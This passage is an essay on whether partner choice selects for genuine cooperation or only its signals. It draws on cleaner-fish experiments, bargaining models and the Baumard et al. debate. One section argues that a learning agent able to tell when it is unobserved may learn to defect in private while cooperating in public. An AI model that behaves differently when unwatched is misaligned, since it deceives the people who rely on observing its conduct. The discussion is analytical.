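# Whether learning agents that choose their partners select for genuine cooperation or for its signals

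## Partner choice, dispositions and signals

Partner choice is one way cooperation can arise among agents with no family ties or common authority. An agent that gets a bad deal leaves for another partner, and agents that need partners compete to look worth choosing. Biologists have described this process in reef fish, and anthropologists have described it in hunter-gatherer bands. Historians have found it among medieval merchants, who traded valuable goods without binding institutions because anyone who cheated risked having nobody to trade with later. Computer scientists now study it in populations of learning programs.

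In all these settings, an agent that looks cooperative attracts more partners and tends to earn more. But agents choosing a partner can judge only by evidence such as a record, a promise or a facial expression. It is an open question whether choosing on such evidence favours agents that are committed to cooperating or agents that merely show signs of commitment. Stating that question precisely requires a little game theory and several distinctions.

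### Two answers to a bad partner

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table below shows commonly used payoffs, with the row player's listed first in each cell.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
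| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same is true for the column player, so two players who reason like this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

A player who will meet the same partner again can answer a defection with a defection, as in tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The biologist Robert Trivers brought this kind of reciprocity into evolutionary theory in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Baumard, André and Sperber class it as partner control, where each player has to take the partner as given and can apply pressure only within the relationship.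 Under partner choice, a player whose partner defects has an outside option, which is whatever it can expect to get by leaving.

The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* has to reckon with both. Other reef fish, its clients, visit it to have parasites removed, but the cleaner would rather eat the mucus that protects their skin, and a bite of mucus is a cheat. Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, describe two reactions from the field. Resident clients, which can reach only one cleaning station, chase the cheat. Visitors with access to several stations swim off and take their next inspection elsewhere. Chasing is partner control and swimming off is partner choice. (Some biologists, these two among them, use "partner control" for every response that makes cheating costly, leaving included. Here the terms stay apart.)

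To test whether either reaction works, Bshary and Grutter replaced the clients with plastic plates carrying prawn and a flake mixture, which cleaners like less than prawn. At the start, prawn made up 91% of the first seven items the 24 cleaners ate. An experimenter then pulled the plate away from eight of the fish whenever they took prawn, chased another eight with the plate when they did so, and let the last eight eat freely. After six sessions, both trained groups took significantly less prawn than before, while the untrained group took only prawn.

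A client that swims away from a cleaner fish need not intend to punish it. Baumard and colleagues point out that the client is indifferent to what happens to the cleaner and simply wants better service. The interaction is also not a Prisoner's Dilemma, since most clients cannot cheat in return. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) models this asymmetry. A client arrives with a need for cleaning, *k*, which the cleaner cannot see. At time *t*, a further moment of cleaning is worth *k* − *t* − *x*(*t*) to the client, where *x*(*t*) is the cleaner's current level of exploitation, and the client leaves when this value reaches zero. A client with few parasites left has little reason to tolerate a bite, so the model predicts that cleaners should cheat less as a visit goes on. Field observations and laboratory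 tests on two species matched this prediction. In the model, the same two fish never meet again, so the risk of losing the client during the visit is enough to restrain the cleaner, whether or not it cares about the client.

Leaving a partner also changes whom an agent meets. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) examines Out-for-Tat, a rule under which an agent stays if both players cooperated and otherwise draws a new partner at random. In a population where half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, two frequent cooperators stay together after a round with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so their partnership lasts an average of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 rounds. A partnership between a frequent cooperator and a frequent defector lasts about 1.1 rounds. Over a long run, frequent cooperators therefore spend about 83% of their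 rounds with other frequent cooperators, compared with 52% for frequent defectors.

Even so, the defector earns more, about 2.9 a round against 2.5, because a new victim costs it nothing. If every separation costs one idle round, the order reverses, with about 1.9 for the cooperator and 1.5 for the defector. Freedom to leave is not enough to make cooperation pay, then; the loss of a partner has to hurt. (The same outside options also bear on how partners divide what they produce together, which is the subject of the next section.)

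### Learning and selection

Differences in payoff change a population only through a process that responds to them, such as learning. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, each agent consists of a single number, its probability of cooperating. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent updates this probability using REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward followed it. Cleaner fish probably learn in a broadly similar way. They have more than 2,000 interactions a day, and Bshary and Grutter think this frequent feedback explains why the fish in their plate experiment learned the rules so fast.

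The other process is selection among types, which can occur without any individual changing. Types that earn higher payoffs leave more descendants or attract more imitators, so they become more common. The usual model is the replicator dynamics, in which the growth rate of a type's share equals its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

Much of the argument about partner choice applies to both processes. An agent that choosers favour earns more, and whatever made them favour it spreads. Choosers can reward only what they know about, so an act that nobody sees or can infer anything from wins no partners.

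Evolution and learning differ in what payoffs act on. Inheritance passes on whole agents, so a disposition that lowers its owner's payoff in private can spread if it raises that payoff by more in public. Reward acts on one action in one kind of situation. If a learner can tell when it is unobserved, and defecting then gives it a higher payoff, learning will tend to make it defect more often when unobserved and leave its public conduct unchanged. An evolutionary argument that commitment raises an agent's overall payoff therefore applies to learners only if they cannot, or do not, tell the two situations apart. The policy-gradient model just described meets this condition by construction, because one number sets an agent's conduct everywhere. The agent can become more or less cooperative, but it cannot learn to cooperate in public while defecting in private. Imitation raises a different difficulty,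 since a copier adopts what it can see of a successful agent, which may be only the signal.

The outcome of learning depends on how agents learn as well as on the payoffs, so a payoff table alone is not enough to predict it. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) follows populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents as they learn to play repeated games. The cooperative outcome is generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. At some intermediate ratios of the benefit of cooperation to its cost, populations reached this outcome only if the agents' learning speeds differed enough. This result concerns partner control rather than partner choice.

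### Conduct, signal and disposition

Conduct is what an agent has done, observed or not. A signal is anything observable that choosers take as evidence about the agent, including its words, its displays of emotion, and any conduct they have witnessed or heard about. A disposition is what the agent would do across situations, including those nobody has observed. Choosers want to know an agent's disposition but have to infer it from signals.

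Clients of cleaner fish judge a cleaner by how it seems to treat other clients. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2006), a client watched two cleaners through one-way mirrors. One was busy feeding on a model of a client, which the experimenters had smeared with prawn, the cleaner's favourite food. The other mostly ignored its model. In each of two years, with 14 trials a year, clients spent significantly more than half their time beside the busy cleaner. They mistook its feeding on prawn for good service.

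The same paper reports an experiment on how an audience affects cleaners. Twelve cleaners fed from two plates at once, and a bite of prawn from either plate led to the removal of both. The second plate represented a bystander. The cleaners learned to feed against their preference more on the first plate than on the second, or than on a plate offered alone. Twelve control fish, whose plates were removed independently, showed no such difference. A client that saw only the cleaner's behaviour at the first plate would have overestimated how cooperatively the cleaner would treat it.

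*Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) describes wild "biting cleaners", which stroke small resident clients with their fins and then bite the larger fish that see this and come over for inspection. In their own experiment, Binning and colleagues injected cleaners with the stress hormone cortisol. Only fish from a crowded reef, where reputation matters more, responded similarly, stroking small clients more and biting large clients more than small ones. The experiment is only tentative evidence of deception, because the difference in biting came mainly from fewer bites to small clients, the comparison covered only two sites, and the observers could not check whether a bite regularly followed a stroke. Still, the biting cleaners' stroking shows how good conduct can be real and yet mislead a fish that relies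 on it as a signal.

People also read signals that are not acts of cooperation. Baumard and colleagues cite an experiment by Philip Tetlock and others about a hospital administrator who must choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought best of an administrator who quickly chose the boy, and were angry at one who agonised first, even if he also chose the boy. His hesitation suggested that he might decide differently another time.

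Baumard and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with two possible partners, Ann and Bob, who have both been reliable as far as anyone knows. Bob respects other people's interests because, and to the extent that, doing so serves his own, while Ann values doing so for its own sake. They differ in behavior only when cheating would be to their advantage. Ann is less likely to cheat then, which makes her the better partner, but a chooser who sees only their identical records cannot tell which of them is Ann.

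### A working definition of genuine cooperation

Ann and Bob act differently when defecting would benefit them and nobody could trace it to them, so we can define "genuine" without knowing their motives. A genuine cooperator, like Ann, is disposed to cooperate even in that situation. An instrumental cooperator cooperates only when it expects to benefit from cooperating. A mimic gives the signal without having the disposition. Bob is an instrumental cooperator, and he is also a mimic whenever people take him for someone like Ann.

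A single, anonymous round of the Prisoner's Dilemma comes close to the required situation, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does and no later partner will hear of it. Experimenters often use the simpler Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Baumard and colleagues read the experimental literature as showing that most people respect others' interests in anonymous situations, even when doing so leaves them worse off. If so, a fair number of people are genuine cooperators in this sense.

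The agent must also be able to tell that it is free to defect. In the last trial of the 2005 experiment, the plates no longer reacted to anything, so every cleaner could have eaten all the prawn first without penalty. Fish trained on fleeing or chasing plates still held back, but they had just been through six sessions in which defecting brought a penalty, and they had no means of knowing that the rule had changed. An agent that cooperates out of habit, or because it wrongly believes it is being watched, can therefore appear committed to cooperating.

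The size of the temptation also matters. In *The interplay between satiation and temptation*, which reports field observations and experiments on the same species, well-fed cleaners ate more against their preference than hungry ones when the plates offered only a weak temptation, but cheated when the temptation was strong. A test at one level of temptation would have missed this. Asking how large an untraceable gain an agent will give up is more informative than sorting agents into genuine and not genuine. In what follows, an agent described as "genuine" may still give way if the gain is large enough.

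### Function and motive

A disposition to cooperate can be genuine even if it spread by attracting partners. The function of a trait is the effect that explains why it spread, and this can differ from the motive of the agent that has it, so the cooperation need not be disguised self-interest. Hunger spread because it kept animals supplied with energy, but people eat because they are hungry and the food is good. Baumard and colleagues similarly distinguish the "ultimate" question of why humans have morality from the "proximate" question of how moral judgement works in the mind. They answer the first by arguing that moral behaviour secures a good reputation as a cooperator, and the second by proposing a genuine moral sense, in which fair dealing counts as good in itself.

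Trivers had already explained why choosers might care about a partner's motive. In a passage that Baumard and colleagues quote, he considers someone who makes amends for a misdeed out of pure calculation. Others should distrust him, because "the calculating spirit that leads this subtle cheater now to compensate" may later lead him to cheat when he is unlikely to be found out. The motive matters here, as in the definition above, because it helps predict future conduct.

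The distinction shows that a trait which evolved for the sake of reputation can still be sincere. Whether it usually is remains a separate question, and the claim that sincerity serves people better than calculation needs its own argument. Sperber and Baumard (2012), in *Moral Reputation*, suggest that acting on real moral motives may be the best way to gain a good reputation. They also suggest that reputation may be too important to leave to the moral sense alone, so a robust concern for it probably evolved as well. On this view, most people act partly from moral motives and partly from concern for their reputation.

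Under this definition, an agent may pass the test out of concern for its partner, respect for a rule or fear of feeling guilty, and all of these count equally. An agent that passes may still be a poor partner in other respects. Baumard and colleagues imagine an altruist who would sacrifice his own interests and those of his partners for the good of the larger group. Few people would choose to work with him, even though his commitment may be real.

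It is also unsettled whether artificial agents have motives at all. The learner in the policy-gradient model is just a probability of cooperating, and saying that it values its partners' interests would add nothing to that description. The question is harder to dismiss for more elaborate systems, and philosophers may not settle it soon. But experimenters do not need an answer to test whether an agent defects when defection is profitable and no one can trace it.

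## Why freedom to change partners favours fair division

Two agents that both gain from working together still have to divide what they produce, and each would prefer a larger share. Baumard and colleagues argue that the freedom to change partners leads to a fair split, by which they mean equal shares for equal contributions and larger shares for partners who contribute more. They support this by comparing agents that can leave with agents that cannot.

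### Dividing the gains with and without an outside option

Suppose two agents can produce ten units in every round if they work together and nothing if they work alone, and neither will ever meet anyone else. They could settle on five each, or on eight and two. The agent with two would get nothing by refusing, so it does better to accept, and it can protect its two units by threatening to stop work for good if its partner takes more. The same threat would sustain a split of nine and one. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Roughly, when patient players meet again and again, any division that leaves both better off than no cooperation can be an equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing its behaviour alone.

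Partner control can therefore explain why two agents cooperate, but not how they divide the gains. Baumard and colleagues expect a power struggle to decide the division, which need not reflect how much each agent contributed. If a dominant agent can commit to taking either eight of ten units or nothing, the other agent's best option is to accept two, even if it contributed more.

Baumard and colleagues apply the marginal value theorem from biology to social life. The theorem implies that at evolutionary equilibrium an animal gets the same marginal benefit from a unit of time or energy in each of its activities. By the same reasoning, an agent that can choose its partners should turn down any venture that returns less per unit invested than it could expect elsewhere. Two agents with the same opportunities elsewhere must then receive the same return from their joint venture, even if one is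 in a stronger position within it. Baumard and colleagues also cite simulations by Chiang (2008) in which fairness emerged among agents that could choose their partners, although partner control alone would have led to unfairness in the same interaction.

### A worked example

In 2011 Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard modelled this argument with a modified Ultimatum Game. In the standard game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. In their version, a responder who rejects an offer meets a new partner and has a 50% chance of being the proposer next time.

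Let the sum be ten units, and let *d* be the cost of finding a new partner. An agent entering a new encounter is equally likely to be on either side of the deal, so it expects 5 units on average, whatever the going offer is. Its outside option is therefore 5 − *d*. A responder accepts anything worth at least that much, and a proposer has no reason to offer more, so the split approaches equality as *d* approaches zero. The offer is 4.5 if *d* is 0.5, 2 if *d* is 3, and zero once *d* reaches 5.

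The agents do not have to work any of this out, because selection or learning can produce the same behaviour. Responders who accept less than 5 − *d* end up with lower payoffs than those who hold out, and proposers who offer less are refused and lose some of their payoff by having to search again.

Equal chances of proposing matter as much as cheap movement. Suppose one agent always has to be the responder, and every proposer knows it. With *d* at 0.5, others receive offers of 4.5. If this agent rejects 4.5, the best it can hope for is another 4.5 less the cost of the search, so it will accept 4. But the next proposer can reason in the same way, which means that the agent can look forward only to 4, and will accept 3.5. After nine such steps the offer reaches zero. A search cost that takes half a unit from an ordinary responder takes everything from a permanent one. (Proposers who had to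 bid against each other for the same responder would stop the slide, but here each makes its offer alone.)

A weaker agent need not be at such a disadvantage. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, Debove, Baumard and André (2015) modelled a population of strong and weak individuals playing a similar game. At the evolutionary equilibrium, the strong shared equally with the weak, and this held across different population sizes and proportions of weak individuals.

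The example above suggests one way this can happen. Suppose the strong always propose when they meet the weak, but when two weak agents meet, each is equally likely to propose. Let *w* be the proportion of weak agents. A weak agent that rejects a strong one's offer *x* meets another weak agent with probability *w* and can then expect 5; otherwise it gets *x* again. The strong proposer's offer settles where *x* = 5*w* + (1 − *w*)*x* − *d*, or *x* = 5 − *d*/*w*. If *d* is 0.5, the weak get 4 when they make up half the population, but nothing when they make up a tenth. As *d* approaches zero, the offer approaches 5 for any proportion of weak agents, because the weak can always hold out for a deal among themselves.

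In the example, the offer is exactly the least that the responder would accept. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, point out that people in experiments typically offer well above that minimum, and that critics have faulted evolutionary models of the game for failing to explain the data and for lacking biological realism. Their own model draws on the group structure of hunter-gatherer populations. So outside options may explain why offers are not tiny without fully explaining human generosity.

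### Unequal effort and unequal talent

Partners seldom contribute equally, so Baumard and colleagues extend the argument, first to differences in effort. Suppose agent A invests three units of time in a venture and agent B invests one, and the venture yields a net gain of 8. If A receives 5 and B receives 3, A would do better to take B's role in three other ventures, earning 9 for the same three units. A no longer gains by switching once its share is three times B's, at 6 and 2, which gives both agents the same return per unit invested.

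The argument about talent is less direct. A talented agent makes every venture it joins productive, while a less talented one often joins ventures where nobody has the talent. The talented agent can therefore expect more elsewhere, and will refuse a share that does not reflect this.

In a version of the worked example with *d* still at 0.5, half the agents are talented, and a venture yields ten units if at least one partner is talented and six if neither is. In equilibrium, a talented agent's outside option is 5 and an untalented agent's is 3. When the two work together, a talented proposer offers 3 and keeps 7, while an untalented proposer offers 5 and keeps 5, so the talented partner averages 6 and the other averages 4. These figures are consistent with the outside options. A talented agent averages 5 with another talented agent and 6 with an untalented one, so it expects 5.5 from a new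 encounter, minus 0.5 for the search, which leaves 5. An untalented agent averages 3 with another untalented agent and 4 with a talented one, so it expects 3.5, which leaves 3 after the same subtraction.

In 2013, Baumard and colleagues acknowledged that their general claim about effort and talent still lacked a formal proof. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) still described the evolutionary rationale for reward according to contribution as unknown, and looked for it using a model of individuals who produce and divide a resource together.

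People often behave as predicted. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of central Africa, the hunter who shoots the first arrow gets an average of 36% of the meat by weight, the owner of the dog that chased the prey gets 21%, and the hunter who shoots the second arrow gets 9%. In an experiment by Cherry and others that Baumard and colleagues discuss, some players in a Dictator Game first earned the money by answering a quiz. Of those who had earned $10, 79% gave nothing to the other player, compared with 19% of those who had been given the $10. Both findings are consistent with people rewarding contributions, but neither shows that they do so because of partner choice.

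More direct evidence comes from what people look for in a partner. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, asked people to choose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they had shared. Choosers typically took the richer of two equally fair partners, but they favoured a poor, fair partner over a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was liable to change.

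### Power, luck and market conditions

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2013 article with commentaries and a reply. Several commentators accepted that outside options affect how people divide things but doubted that the result should be called fairness.

Francesco Guala, of the University of Milan, argued that bargaining power comes from sources such as physical strength, accumulated wealth and membership of a coalition, as well as from effort and talent. Hunter-gatherers can often move away from someone who exploits them, but from about 10,000 BC settled agricultural societies gradually displaced them. Early states grew up in fertile areas surrounded by arid land, so their people had few places to go. Castes and absolute rulers followed, along with moral and religious doctrines that justified them. Guala argued that an account of morality based on mobile hunter-gatherers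 and modern democracies leaves out ten thousand years of unfair norms.

Baumard and colleagues reply that people living in a hierarchy tend to take its basic structure for granted and judge conduct within it. For example, they regard one lord as fairer than another without asking whether there should be lords. When people examine the structure itself, as revolutionaries have done, they often condemn it as unfair. Baumard and colleagues also offer a narrower alternative, that norms of hierarchy come from a separate evolved disposition and are not strictly moral.

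This reply defends the claim that a sense of fairness is universal, but it does much less to show that people in such societies divide things fairly. The outside-option model gives no reason to expect them to. Arid land around a fertile valley raises *d*, and a caste system fixes who proposes and who responds. Guala's history is therefore roughly what the model predicts when people cannot leave or change roles, though it is a serious problem for the claim that partner choice guarantees fair conduct.

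DeScioli (2013) raised a related difficulty. If fairness follows supply and demand, people should regard competitive prices as fair, but they often do not. Many think it unfair for a shop to charge more for snow shovels after a snowstorm. He also borrowed an example from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Annie and Betty can together carry $8 million of treasure out of a cave, Annie and Cathy can carry $6 million, and Betty and Cathy can carry $4 million. Only one pair can form. If Annie and Cathy pair up, the stable division gives Annie $5 million and Cathy $1 million. If Betty and Cathy could carry $6 million, the same formula would give Annie $4 million and Cathy $2 million, although Annie and Cathy's joint work had not changed. It is hard to see why fairness between Annie and Cathy should depend on what Cathy could do with Betty.

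In response, Baumard and colleagues argue that a good partner does not exploit every temporary advantage. Customers want a shopkeeper who is reliably fair over time, just as they want one who will not cheat. In the example, suppose the cost of going elsewhere is normally 0.5 but rises to 3 in a snowstorm, which happens on one occasion in five. A shopkeeper who always bargains as hard as possible leaves the customer with 4.5 on ordinary days and 2 in a storm, an average of 4. One who ignores the storm always leaves the customer with 4.5. Customers who can choose between them in advance should prefer the second shopkeeper.

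The answer is plausible, but it adds to the original model the assumption that customers know how a shopkeeper behaved in earlier storms or can predict how he will behave in the next one. If only outside options mattered, he could raise the price.

The Norwegian economists Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden argued that if mobile partners must receive the marginal value of what they contribute, it should not matter whether that value came from hard work or luck. They concluded that partner choice should make everyone a libertarian, in the sense of accepting even inequalities due to pure luck. In their experiments, however, people disagreed about which inequalities to accept. In one experiment, participants' earnings depended on how much they produced and on a randomly determined price, and a participant then divided a pair's total earnings. Some divided the total equally, some in proportion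 to production, and some in proportion to earnings, including the part due to luck. Across their studies, 20–30% of participants held the last view. All participants faced the same situation and knew where the inequalities came from, so differences in belief could not explain the disagreement.

Baumard and colleagues answer that people can share one sense of fairness and still interpret an artificial game differently. Someone who sees the game as a communal activity will divide equally, someone who sees a joint venture will reward production, and someone who sees a market exchange will respect earnings. This may explain the disagreement, but it does not explain why competition for partners should lead people to discount luck. The model seems to explain only part of this. A lucky find that an agent would lose by leaving does not improve its outside option, so it should not raise the agent's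 share. A windfall that the agent can take to its next partner should raise its share just as talent does, and on that point Cappelen and Tungodden seem to be right.

The anthropologists Daniel Fessler and Colin Holbrook objected that this "market" lacked market dynamics. Would-be cooperators should compete by becoming more generous when they outnumber the places available, and become less generous when they are scarce. Levels of cooperation should therefore vary between places and over time, and people do seem to become more or less moral depending on whom they associate with. DeScioli made a similar point, citing experiments in which offers rose when proposers competed and fell when responders competed.

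Baumard and colleagues distinguish how the benefits are divided, which was all they had formalised, from how much agents cooperate. They maintain that partner choice prevents a biased division if each partner could play the other's role with someone else. Being able to switch roles also helps correct imbalances in supply and demand, since agents will leave an overcrowded role for a more rewarding one. They concede that if everyone in a population cooperates equally, at whatever level, choosing between partners brings no benefit and partner choice cannot change that level. In practice some agents always cooperate more than others, so agents benefit from comparing partners, which favours increasingly cooperative individuals. They also agree that people's moral conduct is flexible, because a good reputation is only one of the things people need.

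### When there is nothing better to do

Whether competition for partners raises cooperation depends on what other opportunities are available. In *Nothing better to do?*, Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021) note that partner choice seems to shape mating and interspecies cooperation in animals, yet nobody has shown that it makes them cooperate more in collective hunts. Their explanation is that hunters need prey as well as partners. If prey is scarce, a hunter's companions have no better hunt to join, however badly it treats them.

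They tested this idea in simulations of 100 individuals moving among patches of resources. Each individual had two small artificial neural networks, whose settings evolved over 1,500 generations. One network ranked the patches using the number of individuals already there and how much they had recently invested in cooperation. The other set the individual's own investment using only the number of others present. Individuals therefore could not respond to a partner's low investment by investing less themselves, which ruled out partner control.

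An individual that invests *x* alongside others who invest an average of *y* receives *F* × (5*x* + 5*y* − *x*²/2). The factor *F* is 1 when the patch holds the ideal number of individuals and falls as the number moves away from that ideal. In a fixed group, an individual does best by investing 5, whatever the others invest. But when *F* is 1, each individual receives 50 if everyone invests 10, compared with 37.5 if everyone invests 5. Investing more than 5 therefore benefits an individual only if it attracts partners.

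When the ideal group size was two, cooperation beyond self-interest evolved only if there were at least 50 patches, enough for all 100 individuals to form pairs. With fewer patches, groups were too large, and individuals had no reason to attract another member because, in the main simulations, a third member reduced everyone's payoff by about 39%. Too many potential partners caused the same problem. When Ecoffet and colleagues kept the number of patches at 20 and varied the population, cooperation evolved only in populations of more than roughly two and fewer than about 40 individuals. Adding patches raised the upper limit.

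When the ideal group had three or more members, cooperation did not evolve at any number of patches tested, because one individual's investment had too little effect on the average quality of its group. Cooperation also failed to evolve when group size did not affect payoffs, and it declined as the penalty for moving increased.

The paper connects these results with lionesses, which often hunt in groups larger than would be best for them. Humans can extract resources from many more situations, so they have more ventures to choose between and more reason to attract partners. The explanation is attractive, but the simulations varied the number of patches and did not model human skills, so it depends on treating greater skill as equivalent to a richer environment. The simulations also concern how much individuals invest, while the worked example concerns how they divide the proceeds, but in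 both cases an agent treats its partner well because the partner could leave for a better option.

### Fair conduct from self-interest

Partner choice makes fair conduct profitable when agents lose little by leaving, can take either role elsewhere and have other ventures worth joining. They don't need to care about fairness. In the worked example, the proposer offers 4.5 because the responder would refuse 4.4.

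Redouan Bshary and Nichola Raihani made this point in their commentary using the cleaner fish described earlier. At 12 cleaning stations, clients jolted, a sign that the cleaner had cheated, an average of only two or three times per 100 seconds of inspection. The cleaners' standards of service were so similar that they seemed to have agreed on them. A preference for fairness requires an agent to compare its own payoff with its partner's, but a client fish could follow a simpler rule and leave whenever it gets less than it expected. Bshary and Raihani think it most likely that cleaners and clients each learn what pays best for themselves.

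Baumard and colleagues propose that human morality evolved in two steps. In the first, calculated self-interest is enough to make people share fairly. A sincere concern for fairness comes only in the second, which needs a separate argument.

The two motives would lead to different offers if a responder misjudged its options. Suppose it believes that finding a new partner would cost 3, when the true cost is 0.5, and would therefore accept an offer of 2. A self-interested proposer who knows about the mistake will offer 2, while one committed to fair terms will still offer 4.5. When responders are well informed, both proposers offer 4.5, so their records don't reveal which motive each has.

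## The case that partner choice selects for real commitment

If a self-interested partner and a committed one have the same record, a chooser has reason to look for other evidence to tell them apart. Several writers, including Trivers, the economist Robert Frank, the philosopher David Gauthier, and Baumard and colleagues, argue that choosers do this well enough to make real commitment the best way to be chosen.

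### Why choosers should distrust calculation

Trivers thought that a person who makes amends out of calculation may cheat later if discovery is unlikely or the victim is unlikely to survive. In both cases, the calculator no longer expects the response that had kept them honest. Generosity and guilt don't depend on expecting a response, so he thought selection may favour people who distrust help with no emotion behind it. Their distrust gives an advantage to anyone who has the emotion and can be seen to have it.

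The payoffs from the first section show how large this advantage could be. Suppose that Ann, who is committed, and Bob, who is not, both cooperate except in the one encounter in ten where defection can't be traced. In those encounters Bob defects and Ann still cooperates. A chooser who always cooperates then averages 3 with Ann and 2.7 with Bob, while Ann herself averages 3 and Bob 3.2. A chooser who could tell them apart would gain 0.3 by picking Ann, and could give her the 0.2 she forgoes and still be better off. If choosers can't tell them apart, they offer both the same terms and Bob stays 0.2 ahead.

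In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, Trivers treats every person as having both altruistic and cheating tendencies, in a balance that depends on the local environment. He counts some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy as adaptations, so he did not expect selection to leave only sincere people. His argument gives a reason for selection to favour sincerity, but other pressures can work against it.

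### Emotions that restrain and then show

Some agreements require people to commit to actions that will later look unattractive. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks which tastes would help people make such commitments. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where trust matters.

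It is hard to see how this could have started, because the first person to blush would have gained no trust from people who didn't know what a blush meant. Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) offers a two-stage explanation, in which the first stage doesn't require observers.

In the first stage, moral emotions help people resist impulses. People tend to give too much weight to immediate rewards and penalties. In one common formula for impatience, a reward or penalty of size *A* that is *D* days away has a felt weight of *A*/(1 + *D*). Suppose cheating brings 10 today and a penalty of 30 in four days. At the moment of temptation the penalty weighs only 6, so the person cheats and ends up 20 worse off. Ten days earlier, the gain would have weighed about 0.9 and the penalty 2, so the same person would have resolved to stay honest. A pang of guilt that weighs more than 4 at the moment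 of temptation is enough to make the person keep that resolution.

Guilt of this kind benefits the person who feels it even if nobody else can detect it. Frank argued that it also makes a good reputation informative. Someone without it would often give in to temptation when the risk wasn't worth taking, and would sometimes get caught, so a long clean record is some evidence that a person feels such guilt.

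In the second stage, other people learn to recognize these emotions. Guilt and sympathy change the face, voice and posture in ways that are hard to control, so once enough people had these emotions, observers could learn which signs went with honesty. People who showed those signs could then win trust, in addition to the self-control the emotions already gave them. The signs need not have evolved for display, so blushing could have begun before anyone knew what it meant.

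The second stage has to do most of the work if the conclusion is to be about genuine cooperators. In the example, guilt of 5 stops a person from cheating when a penalty will follow. But if nobody could trace the act, the same person would weigh a gain of 10 against guilt of 5 and cheat. Only guilt above 10 would prevent that, and self-control gives no reason to have so much. Partners who can judge how strong someone's guilt is do provide a reason, because they can offer more to those who would resist larger temptations. (Frank did not think that this would eliminate mimics, and his model of a mixed population comes later.)

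### From self-interest to an intrinsic motive

Baumard and colleagues' account also has two stages, but it begins with competition for partners. They compare the self-interested sharer of the first stage with an intelligent sociopath, who may bargain, make concessions and even be generous, but never gives anything up without expecting a greater benefit.

The second step begins in a population where fair sharing is already normal. If every candidate offers fair terms, choosers cannot use the terms to decide between them, so they have more reason to look for partners who will keep to those terms even when they could gain by cheating. Competition to be chosen then favours people who value fairness for its own sake.

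Baumard and colleagues give moral motives a narrower role than Trivers does. As they describe his view, moral feelings evolved to motivate people to give resources to others. In their own account, sharing is usually profitable, so self-interest can motivate it, and the moral motive adds reliability.

The order of the steps matters because it affects whether a committed individual can succeed alone. A mutant disposed to share would do badly in a population where nobody returned the favour. But Baumard and colleagues argue that among cooperators competing for partners, a mutant who was fair even when it didn't serve her short-term interests might do better than the rest, even if she were the only one. Her partners would cooperate with her for their own reasons, and choosers would prefer her.

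That argument again assumes that choosers can recognise a committed agent. They may be able to do so indirectly, since a calculating agent can make mistakes that a committed one does not.

### The cost of cheating selectively

An agent that cheats only when it is safe has to recognize those occasions. Baumard and colleagues, and Sperber and Baumard in a separate paper on reputation, argue that this is so difficult that real moral motives may be the best way to secure a good reputation.

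Part of the difficulty is that people often cannot be sure whether anyone is watching. Because people gossip, one wrong guess can lose them many partners besides the one they cheated. Suppose that cheating gains an agent 2, and that every partner who hears of it leaves, which loses the agent 10 each time. If only the victim would find out, the agent gains on average from cheating as long as the chance of discovery is below 20%. If the news would reach 20 partners, the chance has to be below 1%. An agent who dismisses a 3% risk as negligible would then lose 4 on average.

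Working out the risk also takes attention and effort. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.1, looking for safe opportunities to cheat is worthwhile only when more than one in twenty turns out to be safe. Baumard and colleagues acknowledge that a moral person also loses something by passing up chances to cheat, but they think someone who calculates when to cheat may lose more, by risking a huge loss for minor gains.

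Finally, people judge motives by the way someone acts. Participants in Tetlock's experiment were angry at the hospital administrator for hesitating between a boy's life and a million dollars. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time, whichever boy he saved. A mimic therefore has to know which decisions a moral person would find hard, because a simple rule such as always deciding quickly would fail in the second case. There are many smaller tests in everyday life, and Baumard and colleagues mention holding a door a little too briefly or hesitating to offer someone a lift.

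Uncertainty, gossip and the effort of calculation favour not cheating in doubtful cases, but they do not favour restraint when cheating is obviously safe, because the agent then has little to calculate and little risk of error. An agent that cheated only when it was obviously safe would do better than one that never cheated, unless having this exception changed its manner at other times. A genuine cooperator is defined by its restraint in these safe cases, so the argument that partner choice selects for real commitment depends on the claim that an agent's manner reveals its motives.

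Baumard and colleagues cite experiments in which people predicted from indirect cues whether a partner would cooperate. Even if this ability is weak, the cost argument gives some reason to think people rely on moral habits most of the time, though weak detection would leave room for exceptions.

### When constraint pays

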